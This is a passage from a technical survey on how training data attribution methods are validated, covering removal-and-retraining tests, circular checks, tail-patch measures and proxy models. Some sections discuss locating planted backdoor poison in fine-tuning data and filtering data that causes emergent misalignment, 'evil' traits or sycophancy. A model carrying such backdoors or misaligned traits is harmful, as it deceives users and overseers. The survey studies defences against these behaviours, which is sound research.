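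The attack success rate also drops abruptly as poison is deleted. Deleting 75% of the poison worked as well as deleting all of it, so the remaining 125 or so examples were too few to teach the backdoor. A removal test can't distinguish between methods that all find enough poison to cross such a threshold. Near the threshold, averages across runs can mislead. For example, the spread reported for representation similarity would fit two runs that stayed near 80% and one that fell to about 10%.

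With the response loss, LESS found barely more poison than random selection did, yet the average attack success rate fell by 19 points. The reported spread is consistent with a single run in which the backdoor mostly failed to form, so small samples call for caution.

As with removing mislabeled images, most of the effect here depends on how many planted examples a method finds rather than how it ranks each one.

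### When all the examples are bad

An experimenter can separate removal effects from detection by using a training set in which every example is bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used such a set to study emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated the main experiments with bad automotive and educational advice. They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects from household emergencies to what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and a score below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of the original model's replies were aligned, but after training on bad career advice, about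 45% were misaligned.

To turn this behavior into a gradient, Paulo and colleagues used the misaligned model's own replies. For each question $q$ with replies $y_{q1},\dots,y_{q10}$ and alignment scores $s_{q1},\dots,s_{q10}$, they weighted each reply by its distance from the question's average score $\bar s_q$. Written so that a positive weight marks a misaligned reply, the query gradient is, up to a constant,

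$$g=\sum_q\sum_{k=1}^{10}(\bar s_q-s_{qk})\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_{qk}\mid q).$$

If two replies to a question score 1 and 7, their weights are +3 and −3. What the replies share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels, leaving the difference in alignment. Paulo and colleagues compared the resulting gradient with the training gradients using either EK-FAC or gradient cosine.

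They trained 12 models for each filter, combining four random initializations with three data orders. The table gives approximate results for career advice, with influence estimated by EK-FAC.

| Deleted 20% | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
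| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The scores predicted the direction of the change for both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples, and random deletion made almost no difference. Gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so most of the success did not depend on the inverse Hessian. Ranking the examples by training loss or length gave little or no useful information.

The influential examples often contain blatantly bad advice. One tells an aspiring digital marketer to avoid all courses, post at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential examples recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. To test whether such flaws explain influence, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples on properties such as wrongness and overconfidence. These two ratings correlated moderately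 with influence, but selecting training data by the ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

### Testing the middle of the ranking

Removing the highest- and lowest-ranked examples doesn't test the order of those in between. The same results could come from a dataset with a few strong examples, a few weak ones and thousands that are interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues therefore sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten bins of 590 examples and trained models on each bin alone.

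The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential bin than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the least influential bin. Between these two bins, the rate mostly rose with predicted influence. WildGuard's harmfulness scores also rose across the bins, though usually by less from one bin to the next. Comparing bins across the ranking gives much stronger evidence for the ranking than deleting examples from one end of it, but it doesn't test the order of examples within a bin.

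Training on one bin and deleting it are different interventions, but their results roughly agree. If the ten bins were evenly spaced from −20 to +20 points and a model's rate were the average over the bins it trained on, deleting the top two bins would lower the rate by 4.4 points and deleting the bottom two would raise it by the same amount. The observed changes were about −5 and almost +10 points. Averaging closely matches the effect of deleting the top bins but accounts for only about half the effect of deleting the bottom ones.

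Models trained only on the least influential 20% of examples were still broadly misaligned. They gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Influence therefore partly reflects how strongly an example teaches the narrow task, and may be less useful for explaining why training on that task affects other behavior.

### Good advice in the mixture

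Harmfulness scores do little to distinguish examples when all of them are harmful. Paulo and colleagues made the task easier for WildGuard by training the model on equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard then identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC.

The advantage in detection did not carry over to removal. The main text first describes the two methods as equally able to change the misalignment rate, then calls EK-FAC the better filter. The appendix comparison supports a small advantage for EK-FAC. Removing EK-FAC's top 20% of examples left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top 20%, and removing EK-FAC's bottom 20% left slightly more than removing WildGuard's bottom 20%.

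All of the examples in WildGuard's top 20% were bad advice, compared with 96% of those in EK-FAC's. After deletion, bad advice made up 37.5% of the remaining data for WildGuard and about 38.5% for EK-FAC. The model trained on the EK-FAC-filtered data was slightly less misaligned even though that data contained slightly more bad advice, so EK-FAC seems to have chosen bad examples with larger effects.

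AUC measures how well a method separates all the good examples from all the bad ones. If half the examples in a dataset are bad, a filter that deletes only 20% of the dataset can't remove all the bad ones. Its success depends on which bad examples it removes, which AUC doesn't measure.

### Whether the scores are specific to one model

If a method only detects bad content, its ranking should work about equally well for every model. Paulo and colleagues tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They computed gradient-cosine scores with one model and used them to filter another model's training data.

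Rankings from different models mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6 on automotive advice, and some correlations were negative on career and educational advice. Rankings from the same model trained with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of the disagreement between models.

Retraining gave a similar result. When OLMo, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned, the model's own scores generally produced a larger gap between deleting the most influential 20% of the data and deleting the least influential 20% than borrowed scores did. Borrowed scores still had some effect, which suggests that part of the ranking reflects properties of the text that affect many models.

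A harmfulness classifier that looks only at the text can't explain why a model's own scores would work better than another model's. Similarity in the model's internal representation still could, because that representation also differs between models. Paulo and colleagues compared their methods with harmfulness, loss, length and the ratings of wrongness and related properties, but not with a measure of this similarity.

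### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared influence methods with scores based on the model's internal representation in *Concept Influence*. They started with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Their method, also called Concept Influence, uses the activation along this direction, $\langle v,a(q)\rangle$, as the behavior surrogate in an ordinary influence function. This is meant to keep the scores from depending too much on the wording of one query.

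They then derived cheaper methods by dropping parts of the formula. Replacing both the inverse Hessian and the interaction between training and query inputs with identity matrices leaves the product of $v$ and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. A rough further approximation gives the projection difference,

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

where $y$ is the training response to the prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the response that the model would have given before fine-tuning. The simplest version, the vector filter, keeps only $v^\top a(x,y)$. It measures how much an example resembles the trait and ignores whether the model would already have responded that way.

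For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142 seconds. A standard influence function took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to math problems. They deleted examples from either end of each ranking, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the new model's replies were.

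Concept Influence changed the evil rating most on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute beat standard influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful training text resembles the replies the rating is meant to detect. Wrong answers to math problems don't resemble evil replies, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. On these problems, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the influence methods.

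The math problems are therefore the better test of whether attribution adds anything. On medical advice, a method can succeed by finding text that resembles the unwanted behavior. To succeed on the math problems, it needs some information about what the model learns from text that doesn't resemble that behavior.

This pattern did not hold everywhere. For sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the projection difference was the best method for Qwen on opinions and medical advice. With Llama 3.1 8B, standard influence functions did worse than the vector-based methods on both traits. Insecure code caused no misalignment in that model, so there was none to reverse by deleting examples.

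Kowal and colleagues also filtered real conversations from the OpenAssistant project, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. The smaller dataset may explain part of this lower rating, since the rating generally rose with the number of conversations.

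### A ranking that failed its own prediction

Deletion does not always work as the scores predict. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. As a surrogate for abstention, they used the average log-likelihood of reference responses to 300 such questions.

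They selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted those examples or doubled their weight. Deleting supposedly helpful examples should have reduced abstention, and doubling their weight should have increased it. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes in the wrong direction, and the modified data showed no reliable advantage over the unmodified data. Other weights did not produce the expected pattern either.

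Luo and colleagues then kept the selected prompts and rewrote their responses. The models abstained more when the new responses were refusals and less when they were direct answers. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, although the supposedly helpful and harmful examples should have opposite effects when left unchanged.

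This makes the ranking useful for a developer who is willing to write new responses. It isn't evidence that the scores predict the effect of deletion, because rewriting changes what the model learns from an example, and Luo and colleagues say the influence function doesn't predict the effect of that change. The ranking may have identified prompts that raise the question of whether to abstain, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, without correctly estimating the effect of the original responses.

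Several differences may explain why deletion worked for Paulo and colleagues but not here. They deleted 20% of the data, eight times the share deleted here, and their whole dataset taught the unwanted behavior. Their surrogate also contrasted good and bad replies to the same question, while the likelihood of a reference response depends heavily on its wording. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

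### Choosing the controls

Removal results can be hard to interpret without a random-deletion comparison. For example, in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. Their method flagged examples that seemed to affect unintended features of the model, and human reviewers decided which to delete. Accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, or nine more correct responses.

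The new model answered ten more harmless requests and refused one fewer harmful request. Deleting more refusals than helpful answers could have the same effect, regardless of which refusals were deleted. The model had also scored 85.0% before any fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a matched random deletion, that the training sets differed in size and composition, and that they used only one seed. If a dataset has distinct types of example, the randomly deleted set should contain the same number of each type as the chosen set.

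Another check is to compare this model with one trained after deleting the opposite end of the ranking. Both models train on the same amount of data, so a gap between them can't come from the amount alone. The comparison also tests the sign of the scores, which a method based only on gradient length would tend to get wrong. Random deletion is still needed to show which end caused the gap. In the career-advice experiment, about two thirds of the gap came from deleting the least influential examples.

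A content classifier can test whether the chosen examples matter only because they are bad, but it has to be good at grading how bad they are. WildGuard correctly judged all the bad advice harmful, and Paulo and colleagues concede that a better measure of harmfulness might have ranked it better. A vector filter or representation similarity would instead test whether the chosen examples merely resemble the unwanted replies.

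Deletion also shortens training. With batches of 16 and one pass through the data, training takes about 369 steps on the full career-advice dataset and 295 on the remaining 80%. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to equalize the number of steps, and the results hardly changed. Repetition gives the remaining examples more weight, so neither version isolates the effect of deletion perfectly, but because the two agree, the difference in training length probably doesn't explain the results.

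Training for the same number of steps matters far more when only a small part of the data remains. One percent of the career advice data is 59 examples, or four training steps, and the learning rate takes ten steps to warm up. Unless the examples are repeated, training on them barely changes the model, whichever examples are chosen. When the number of steps was held roughly constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment caused by the full dataset, and the least influential 1% produced very little.

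Two training runs can differ by chance even when they have the same number of steps. Luo and colleagues presented the data in the same order in every run, so that reshuffling could not cause the differences they measured. Paulo and colleagues averaged over three data orders and four initializations. A fixed order makes small effects easier to detect, but averaging shows whether they persist when the order changes.

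## How a validation becomes circular

A validation is circular when its outcome depends on the same assumption, signal or data that produced the scores it is meant to test. If the shared part is wrong, the scores can pass anyway, because the test contains the same error.

A validation can be weak without being circular. Finding randomly flipped labels is a weak test of attribution because a ranking by loss can also pass it. But the flips don't depend on gradients or influence, so a method can fail the test whatever its assumptions. A good baseline shows how weak such a test is. In a circular test, a baseline that doesn't share the method's assumption starts at a disadvantage, so beating it proves little. A larger sample makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the error that the method and the test share.

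A circular test can still catch other faults, such as a programming mistake. It can also be a sound test of a narrower claim.

### A test step that repeats the score

Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch measure for fact tracing. It trains a finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and records how the probability of the answer changes. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* takes the step on all the top-ranked examples at once and describes the result as their "direct, causal impact".

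The earlier first-order formula for a single training step shows how close this measure is to the scores it tests. An optimizer moves the parameters by $-\eta\,P\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the passage and $P$ is a matrix called a preconditioner. It is the identity for plain gradient descent. For Adam or Adafactor it is roughly a diagonal matrix that shrinks the step for parameters whose gradients are usually large. Let $L(q,\theta)=-\ln p_\theta(y\mid u)$ be the loss on the query, where $y$ is the answer and $u$ the prompt. To first order, the step raises the answer's log-probability by

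$$\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top P\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

This is a gradient dot product with $P$ in the middle, the same form as most gradient-based attribution scores, apart from any normalization.

An invented example with two parameters shows what such a test can miss. The query's gradient is (1, 1), passage A's is (3, 0) and passage B's is (0, 2), so the dot products with the query are 3 for A and 2 for B. A plain gradient step with $\eta=0.01$ raises the query's log-probability by about 0.03 when taken on A and 0.02 when taken on B, so the tail-patch measure also ranks A above B. Now suppose the rest of the training data constrains the first parameter much more strongly than the second, so that the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The influence function then gives 0.3 for A and 2 for B. If it is accurate, removing B and retraining would affect the query nearly seven times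 as much as removing A.

The tail-patch result is correct about what one more step would do. It becomes circular only when someone uses it as evidence about retraining.

When Chang and colleagues searched all of C4 with gradients corrected for the optimizer, the cosine had a tail-patch score of +1.95 percentage points and the unnormalized dot product only +0.04, although the first-order formula suggests that the unnormalized product should find the passages with the largest tail-patch effects. They conclude that normalization removes noise. Another possible reason is that their optimizer, Adafactor, normally caps the size of an update. Under a cap, the step depends mainly on the gradient's direction, which would make the cosine a closer match to the step's effect.

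### Checking the tail-patch measure by retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, checked the measure against full retraining. Their attribution method, DABGO, runs the tail-patch step in reverse. It takes ten gradient steps toward a generated text and ten away from it, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two models. A dot product is symmetric, so to first order DABGO computes the same kind of product as the tail-patch step, with an approximate inverse Fisher matrix as $P$. Both DABGO and their version of the measure take absolute values, so they treat text that opposes the output like text that supports it.

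The experiment used a small GPT-2-style model trained on 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg. One step on each method's top 20 passages changed the likelihood of the generated text by an average of 471% for DABGO, 259% for the text encoder Gecko, 104% for BM25 and 61% for TrackStar, compared with 43% for random passages. TrackStar is a gradient method but did little better than random, so sharing the approximation doesn't guarantee a high score. However, the experiment ran TrackStar without its query-specific correction. The averages may depend on a few texts, because a likelihood can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit.

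For the retraining check, Berdoz and colleagues removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data, and trained new models from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages consistently gave the highest loss on the generated text. Retraining doesn't rely on the one-step approximation, and it distinguishes a rise in loss from a fall, so DABGO's lead was not just a product of the tail-patch measure.

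However, the check covered only four test samples and had no random-removal baseline. It shows that the two measures chose the same winner from four methods, but it doesn't show that tail-patch scores predict retraining effects. A related method has done badly in image models. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) tested AbU, which unlearns the generated image using a Fisher matrix and measures the effect on the training images. In removal-and-retraining tests, AbU's average scores on three datasets were between 0.510 and 0.548, where 0.5 is chance.

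*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides a second check. It used tail-patch scores for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters because LDS would have required too much retraining. On a small GPT-2 model, tail-patch scores and LDS rose together across methods, except for representation similarity, the only method in the paper's main comparison that didn't use gradients. This supports using tail-patch scores to choose between gradient methods, but not to compare those methods with similarity baselines, where circularity would do the most harm.

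They also deleted single examples from a 1,024-example task and retrained the model, using 50 pairs of random seeds for 50 deletions. LoRIF's scores had a correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger gradient records. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF's best tail-patch score was 1.8 times LoGRA's. The retraining test also ranked LoRIF higher, but by a much smaller margin, although the two tests used different models and settings.

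*STRIDE* (2026) subtracts the change that random examples produce from its tail-patch results. This control removes the general effect of further training, which was large in the Gutenberg model, but leaves the shared gradient product in place. To test for that, an experimenter has to compare predictions with the results of retraining over many removals. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does so for 48 removals and eight queries in each of four stretches of training. The median correlation between predicted and measured changes in held-out loss was 0.99 in three stretches and 0.86 in the fourth.

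### Further training as a reference standard

Someone who downloads a published model often has neither its training code nor its earlier checkpoints, and so can't retrain it to see what an example contributed. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose asking how sensitive the finished model is to the example instead. Their reference standard is further training:

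$$a_i=\mathbb E_\xi\big[f(\hat\theta+\Delta\theta(D_{-i},\xi))-f(\hat\theta+\Delta\theta(D,\xi))\big].$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $D_{-i}$ is the same set without example $i$, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters when training continues from their final values $\hat\theta$. The subtraction removes the effect of training for longer. The average is over $\xi$, the random order of the data, using 100 seeds.

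They present such a standard as better than proxy tasks like label-error detection, but then support it partly with that same task. They flipped 20% of the labels in a subset of each dataset and ranked the examples by their further-training scores. The AUC was 0.758 and 0.627 on two tabular datasets and 0.995 on a set of sentiment-labeled sentences.

Gradient methods are trusted partly because they find flipped labels. If researchers also use flipped labels to validate further training, and then validate gradient methods by their agreement with further training, no step checks either method against retraining. Both could succeed at finding flipped labels because those examples have high loss.

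The reference scores were only modestly better than chance at finding flipped labels on that dataset, with an AUC of 0.627, so another method could easily find more flipped labels without approximating the reference scores any better.

Wei and colleagues have better reasons for their proposal. Further training measures sensitivity directly, so using it for that purpose doesn't need a label test as justification. When the training loss is strictly convex and the optimizer finds the minimum, further training and retraining give the same model. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't seem possible to estimate what an example contributed during training from the final model alone.

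They also defend further training as the standard on the grounds that existing gradient methods approximate it. They derive the gradient dot product from a first-order expansion of the further-training problem and influence functions from a second-order one, without assuming that the loss is convex or that training has converged. This helps explain what the methods compute, but it is weaker support for the standard, because a standard chosen for its agreement with existing methods would favor them.

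The methods did not consistently match this standard, though. Gradient dot products often agreed with it well at first, but less so as further training continued. Influence functions agreed with it more steadily but never reached the same peak. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tabular data.

They also showed the gap between sensitivity and contribution by retraining from scratch without individual examples on two small regression datasets. The gradient scores were nearly uncorrelated with the retraining results, although they agreed with the results of further training on the same data. Agreement with further training therefore supports a claim about the finished model, but not about how the model came to be.

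### Settings tuned on the test

Wei and colleagues set the damping of two influence-function methods to 0.01 instead of 0.001 because this improved agreement with further training, and they found that agreement kept rising with damping. A likely reason is that $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$ as the damping $\lambda$ grows, so the influence function becomes a scaled gradient dot product, which is a good match for a short period of training. Tuning can therefore change which quantity a score estimates, as well as how accurate the estimate is.

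The same thing happens when a researcher tunes on a downstream task. For example, switching TracIn's surrogate to the logit improved label-error detection. Success after such tuning is evidence that the tuned score suits the task, but it is weak evidence that the score predicts the results of retraining, because the researcher would have kept the same setting even if it had made those predictions worse.

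Tuning also inflates the result by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each measured score has independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high.

Many settings are possible. Wang and colleagues, who found that damping could triple LDS, also varied the checkpoint and the number of dimensions kept after compressing the gradients. A checkpoint from epoch 5 was best for a small network on handwritten digits but poor for a larger network on photos.

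The settings also interact. TRAK's LDS had sometimes fallen when researchers kept more gradient dimensions, a puzzling result because compression discards information. Wang and colleagues traced this to damping that was too low and found that keeping more dimensions helped once damping was tuned. Tuning one setting while leaving another at its default can therefore make the worse design look better. Wang and colleagues used only LDS, so their study doesn't show how often the settings that do best on a downstream task also predict retraining best.

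They offer a way to choose damping without retraining or a task score. Let $F$ be the average, over the training set, of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. For a query with behavior gradient $\nabla f$, define

$$t_k=\nabla f^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,\nabla f,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}.$$

The ratio $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. For each candidate $\lambda$, the procedure averages $\xi$ over a set of queries, then picks the $\lambda$ whose average is closest to 0.5. In six combinations of data, model and compression, this generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often came close to the best value.

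Wang and colleagues kept the target of 0.5 because it worked across their experiments, not because they had derived it. This is a mild case of tuning on the test. The risk is small, since they used the same value in every experiment and report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well.

Retraining-based tests can have the same problem. Serrà and colleagues combined the rankings of seven attribution methods, weighting each one based loosely on its average result in their own retraining tests. They evaluated the combination on the three datasets used in those tests. It scored 0.801 on captioned photos, compared with 0.757 for their best single method, but only 0.834 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.897. They present this as an initial exploration. A cleaner test would set the weights using two datasets and evaluate the combination on the third.

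To avoid circularity, a researcher can choose every setting on one group of queries, corrupted labels or target tasks, then report results on another. The baselines need the same number of tuning attempts as the attribution method. If the claim is about retraining, the researcher should run the retraining test with the settings that performed best on the task.

### Shared queries and graders

A grader can score a method higher because both define similarity in the same way. In their removal-and-retraining tests, Serrà and colleagues used four graders to measure how much the generated images changed. SSIM compares local image structure, SSCD is a network for detecting copies, LPIPS estimates perceived difference, and CLIP compares content. The table gives their results on captioned photos for two image encoders and their own unlearning method, MUCS.

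| Ranking method | SSIM | SSCD | LPIPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.678 | 0.705 | 0.719 | 0.764 |
| DINO similarity | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.710 | 0.766 |
| MUCS | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.715 |

The similarity methods beat MUCS only when CLIP was the grader. An experimenter who used CLIP alone would have concluded that similarity was the better attribution method. DINO is a different network from CLIP but gained in the same way, so a grader's independence depends on whether it responds to different features of the image, not on whether it is a different network. The similarity methods' advantage also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, with CLIP as the grader, MUCS scored 0.868 and CLIP similarity scored 0.646.

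Queries can also play both roles, as in TrackStar, whose correction matrix includes their gradients. Chang and colleagues gave the queries' part of the matrix a weight of 0.90 in the Wikipedia search and 0.99 in the C4 search. In the Wikipedia search, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. They chose these weights by a rule about how many shared directions to suppress, but they also compared four values and found that the chosen ones worked well. All their reported experiments used the same sample of facts.

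Building the matrix from the test questions' gradients doesn't reveal which passages state a fact, and anyone who asks a question can compute its gradient. But a person with a single question wouldn't have thousands of similar ones to build the matrix from. Building it from half of the facts and testing on the other half would show how much of the gain carries over to new questions. Held-out queries matter even more for a broad behavior such as misalignment, because scores built from a few dozen prompts may reflect the wording of those prompts.

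Language-model judges raise a similar concern. In the bad-advice experiments, Paulo and colleagues used alignment ratings both to build the query gradient and to count misaligned replies after filtering. Suppose the judge wrongly rates curt replies as misaligned. The query gradient will then point partly toward curtness, and the method will select curt training examples. Filtering them out will make the model politer, so the judge will count fewer misaligned replies. A control that deletes random examples would not reveal the error, but human raters or a second judge without the same bias could.

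Li, Le and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how relevant each method's top-ranked example was to the query, on a scale of 1 to 5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGRA 2.49. The test isn't circular, because the judge played no part in computing the attribution scores. But it favors examples that resemble the query, as a similarity baseline would, so it is weak evidence about the effects of retraining.

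### Tuning for the task alone

A practitioner who wants to clean a dataset may reply that none of this matters if the detector finds label errors. They can hand-check 500 labels, use 250 of them to choose the damping, checkpoint and surrogate, and measure the detector on the other 250. If it finds errors efficiently there, they have good reason to use it on the rest of the data, whether or not its scores predict the effects of retraining.

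This reply holds when the tuning data resemble the data the method will run on, the final measurement uses examples held out from tuning, and the measured outcome is what the practitioner wants. A detector tuned on random label flips may fail on human labeling errors, and a filter tuned to raise a judge's scores may leave the unwanted behavior in place.

The reply also applies only to the task the practitioner tested. If a company selects training data with tuned attribution scores and later uses the same scores to divide royalties among authors, its success at selection doesn't justify the payments, which depend on what each author's work contributed to the model. Tuning the scores for selection didn't test whether they measure that contribution.

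## Studies that measure usefulness and retraining accuracy together

Paying authors by scores tuned for data selection would be safer if methods that select data well also tended to predict the results of retraining well. Researchers can check this by measuring several methods, or several versions of one method, on both abilities. Few have done so, because LDS needs dozens or hundreds of retrained models. Data selection adds to the compute because each setting a researcher tries requires training a model on the selected data, as Wang and colleagues point out. Label-error detection is the easiest task to compare with LDS because it needs only one trained model.

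### Scores from a substitute model

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied how an outsider who has the training data but not the model can do attribution. A musician seeking payment from the owner of a commercial music generator could be in this position. The outsider can train a substitute model, called a proxy, on the same data and compute attribution scores from it.

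They used LDS to test proxies for three target models. For each proxy, they computed TRAK scores, summed them over each of 50 random halves of the data, and compared the sums with the outputs of the target model retrained on those halves. The retrained models came from a public benchmark library that offers label-error detection, leave-one-out correlation and LDS for the same attribution methods. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-9 image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs.

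| Proxy | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same design and size | 1.00× | 0.324 |
| Same design, deeper | 2.28× | 0.277 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31× | 0.099 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015× | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055× | 0.137 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013× | 0.054 |

How closely a proxy model's design matched the target's mattered more than the proxy's size. TinyResNet, with about 1/66 of the target's parameters, kept two thirds of the LDS, while ResNet-18 kept less than a third. Training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs brought the outputs closer but barely changed the LDS, so models with similar outputs can still give different attribution scores.

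Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how small a proxy model can be for both attribution and data selection. For attribution, they computed TRAK scores from image classifiers of different widths and measured LDS against the largest one, the target. On ImageNet, LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller.

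Khaddaj and colleagues selected data with DSDM, a method that chooses training data by its estimated effect on a target task. They used proxy models with 125 to 760 million parameters to select text for training a 760-million-parameter language model. The targets were LAMBADA and SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Every proxy's selection beat random data on both. As the proxy shrank, the gain stayed the same until the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's training compute. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a quarter of the compute means about half the parameters. The smallest proxy used about 1/37 of the compute.

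A somewhat smaller proxy is therefore adequate by both measures, but they differ greatly on how much smaller it can be. This difference doesn't show that selection needs more accurate scores than LDS does, because the attribution tests used images and the selection tests used text.

Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of target matters. They trained small and large language models on each of ten training sets and compared the resulting losses, without using attribution scores. The small models used 370 times less compute, but their losses still tracked the large model's on four of six test sets. They tracked it less well on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Since SQuAD was one of the two selection targets, part of the decline in selection may come from differences between small and large models on that task, which even perfect attribution for the small model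 couldn't remove.

On two other tests, small models answered no better than random guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with the large model's as the training data changed. A small model can therefore help identify the data that improves a larger model at a task, even if the small model itself does no better than chance.

### Scores from models that never saw the data

Zhang, Deng and colleagues computed scores from untrained networks with random parameters. They tested TRAK, TracIn, the influence function and representer point selection, which multiplies the similarity of two examples' last-layer features by a training signal. They used a logistic regression and a small network to classify handwritten digits, and the ResNet-9 to classify cats and dogs.

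TRAK did clearly better than chance on both LDS and finding flipped labels, and it improved on both when the experimenters averaged over more untrained networks. TracIn and the influence function also beat chance on both, but by smaller margins. Representer point selection was close to chance on both. The methods therefore ranked in broadly the same order on LDS and label-error detection in this experiment.

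A removal-and-retraining test on the small network gave a less clear result. Deleting the top-ranked examples from any of the four methods changed more predictions than deleting random examples, even when the scores came from an untrained network. Representer point selection therefore passed this retraining-based test but roughly failed the other, although this one used different data and only 500 training examples.

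They repeated the comparison with GPT-2, a small language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. TRAK scores computed before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores computed afterward. For each set of scores, they then fine-tuned a new model on the top-scoring 60% of the training data. Both selections gave about the same loss, which was lower than the loss with random data.

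Neither near-tie is very informative. In the proxy experiment, scores from fine-tuned GPT-2 had an LDS of 0.169, so a third of the gap between 0.182 and 0.161 may be variation between runs. In the selection experiment, any two subsets that each hold 60% of the data must share at least a third of their examples, and two random ones share about 60%, which limits how different the resulting models can be. The experimenters also measured the loss on the same evaluation set they used to compute the scores, so the result doesn't show how well the selections would work on new text.

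The success of untrained networks still needs an explanation, because an untrained network has learned nothing from any example, so its scores can't reflect how examples shaped it. If such scores predict the results of retraining, a positive LDS is not evidence that a method has identified how training examples shaped a particular model.

The counterfactual reading survives, however. LDS tests predictions about models that a given recipe would produce from different data, and nothing prevents someone from making good predictions of that kind before training starts. The earlier one-step formula for logistic regression shows how. Replace the similarity of the inputs with a kernel $k(x,x_q)$ built from the network's gradients, and suppose the untrained network gives each of two labels a probability of about 0.5. One training step then changes the query's logit by

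$$-\eta\,(0.5-y)\,k(x,x_q)=\pm\,0.5\,\eta\,k(x,x_q),$$

with a plus sign for label 1 and a minus sign for label 0. Every example has a training signal of the same strength, so the score is the similarity of two inputs, as the untrained network measures it, with a sign taken from the label. If training changes the kernel only moderately, this signed similarity will remain a rough guide to the effect of training on each example.

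Part of a method's LDS may therefore come from similarity plus labels. How much is unknown, because Zhang, Deng and colleagues included no similarity baseline. Representer point selection has a poor LDS, which suggests that last-layer features alone are not enough for a high score.

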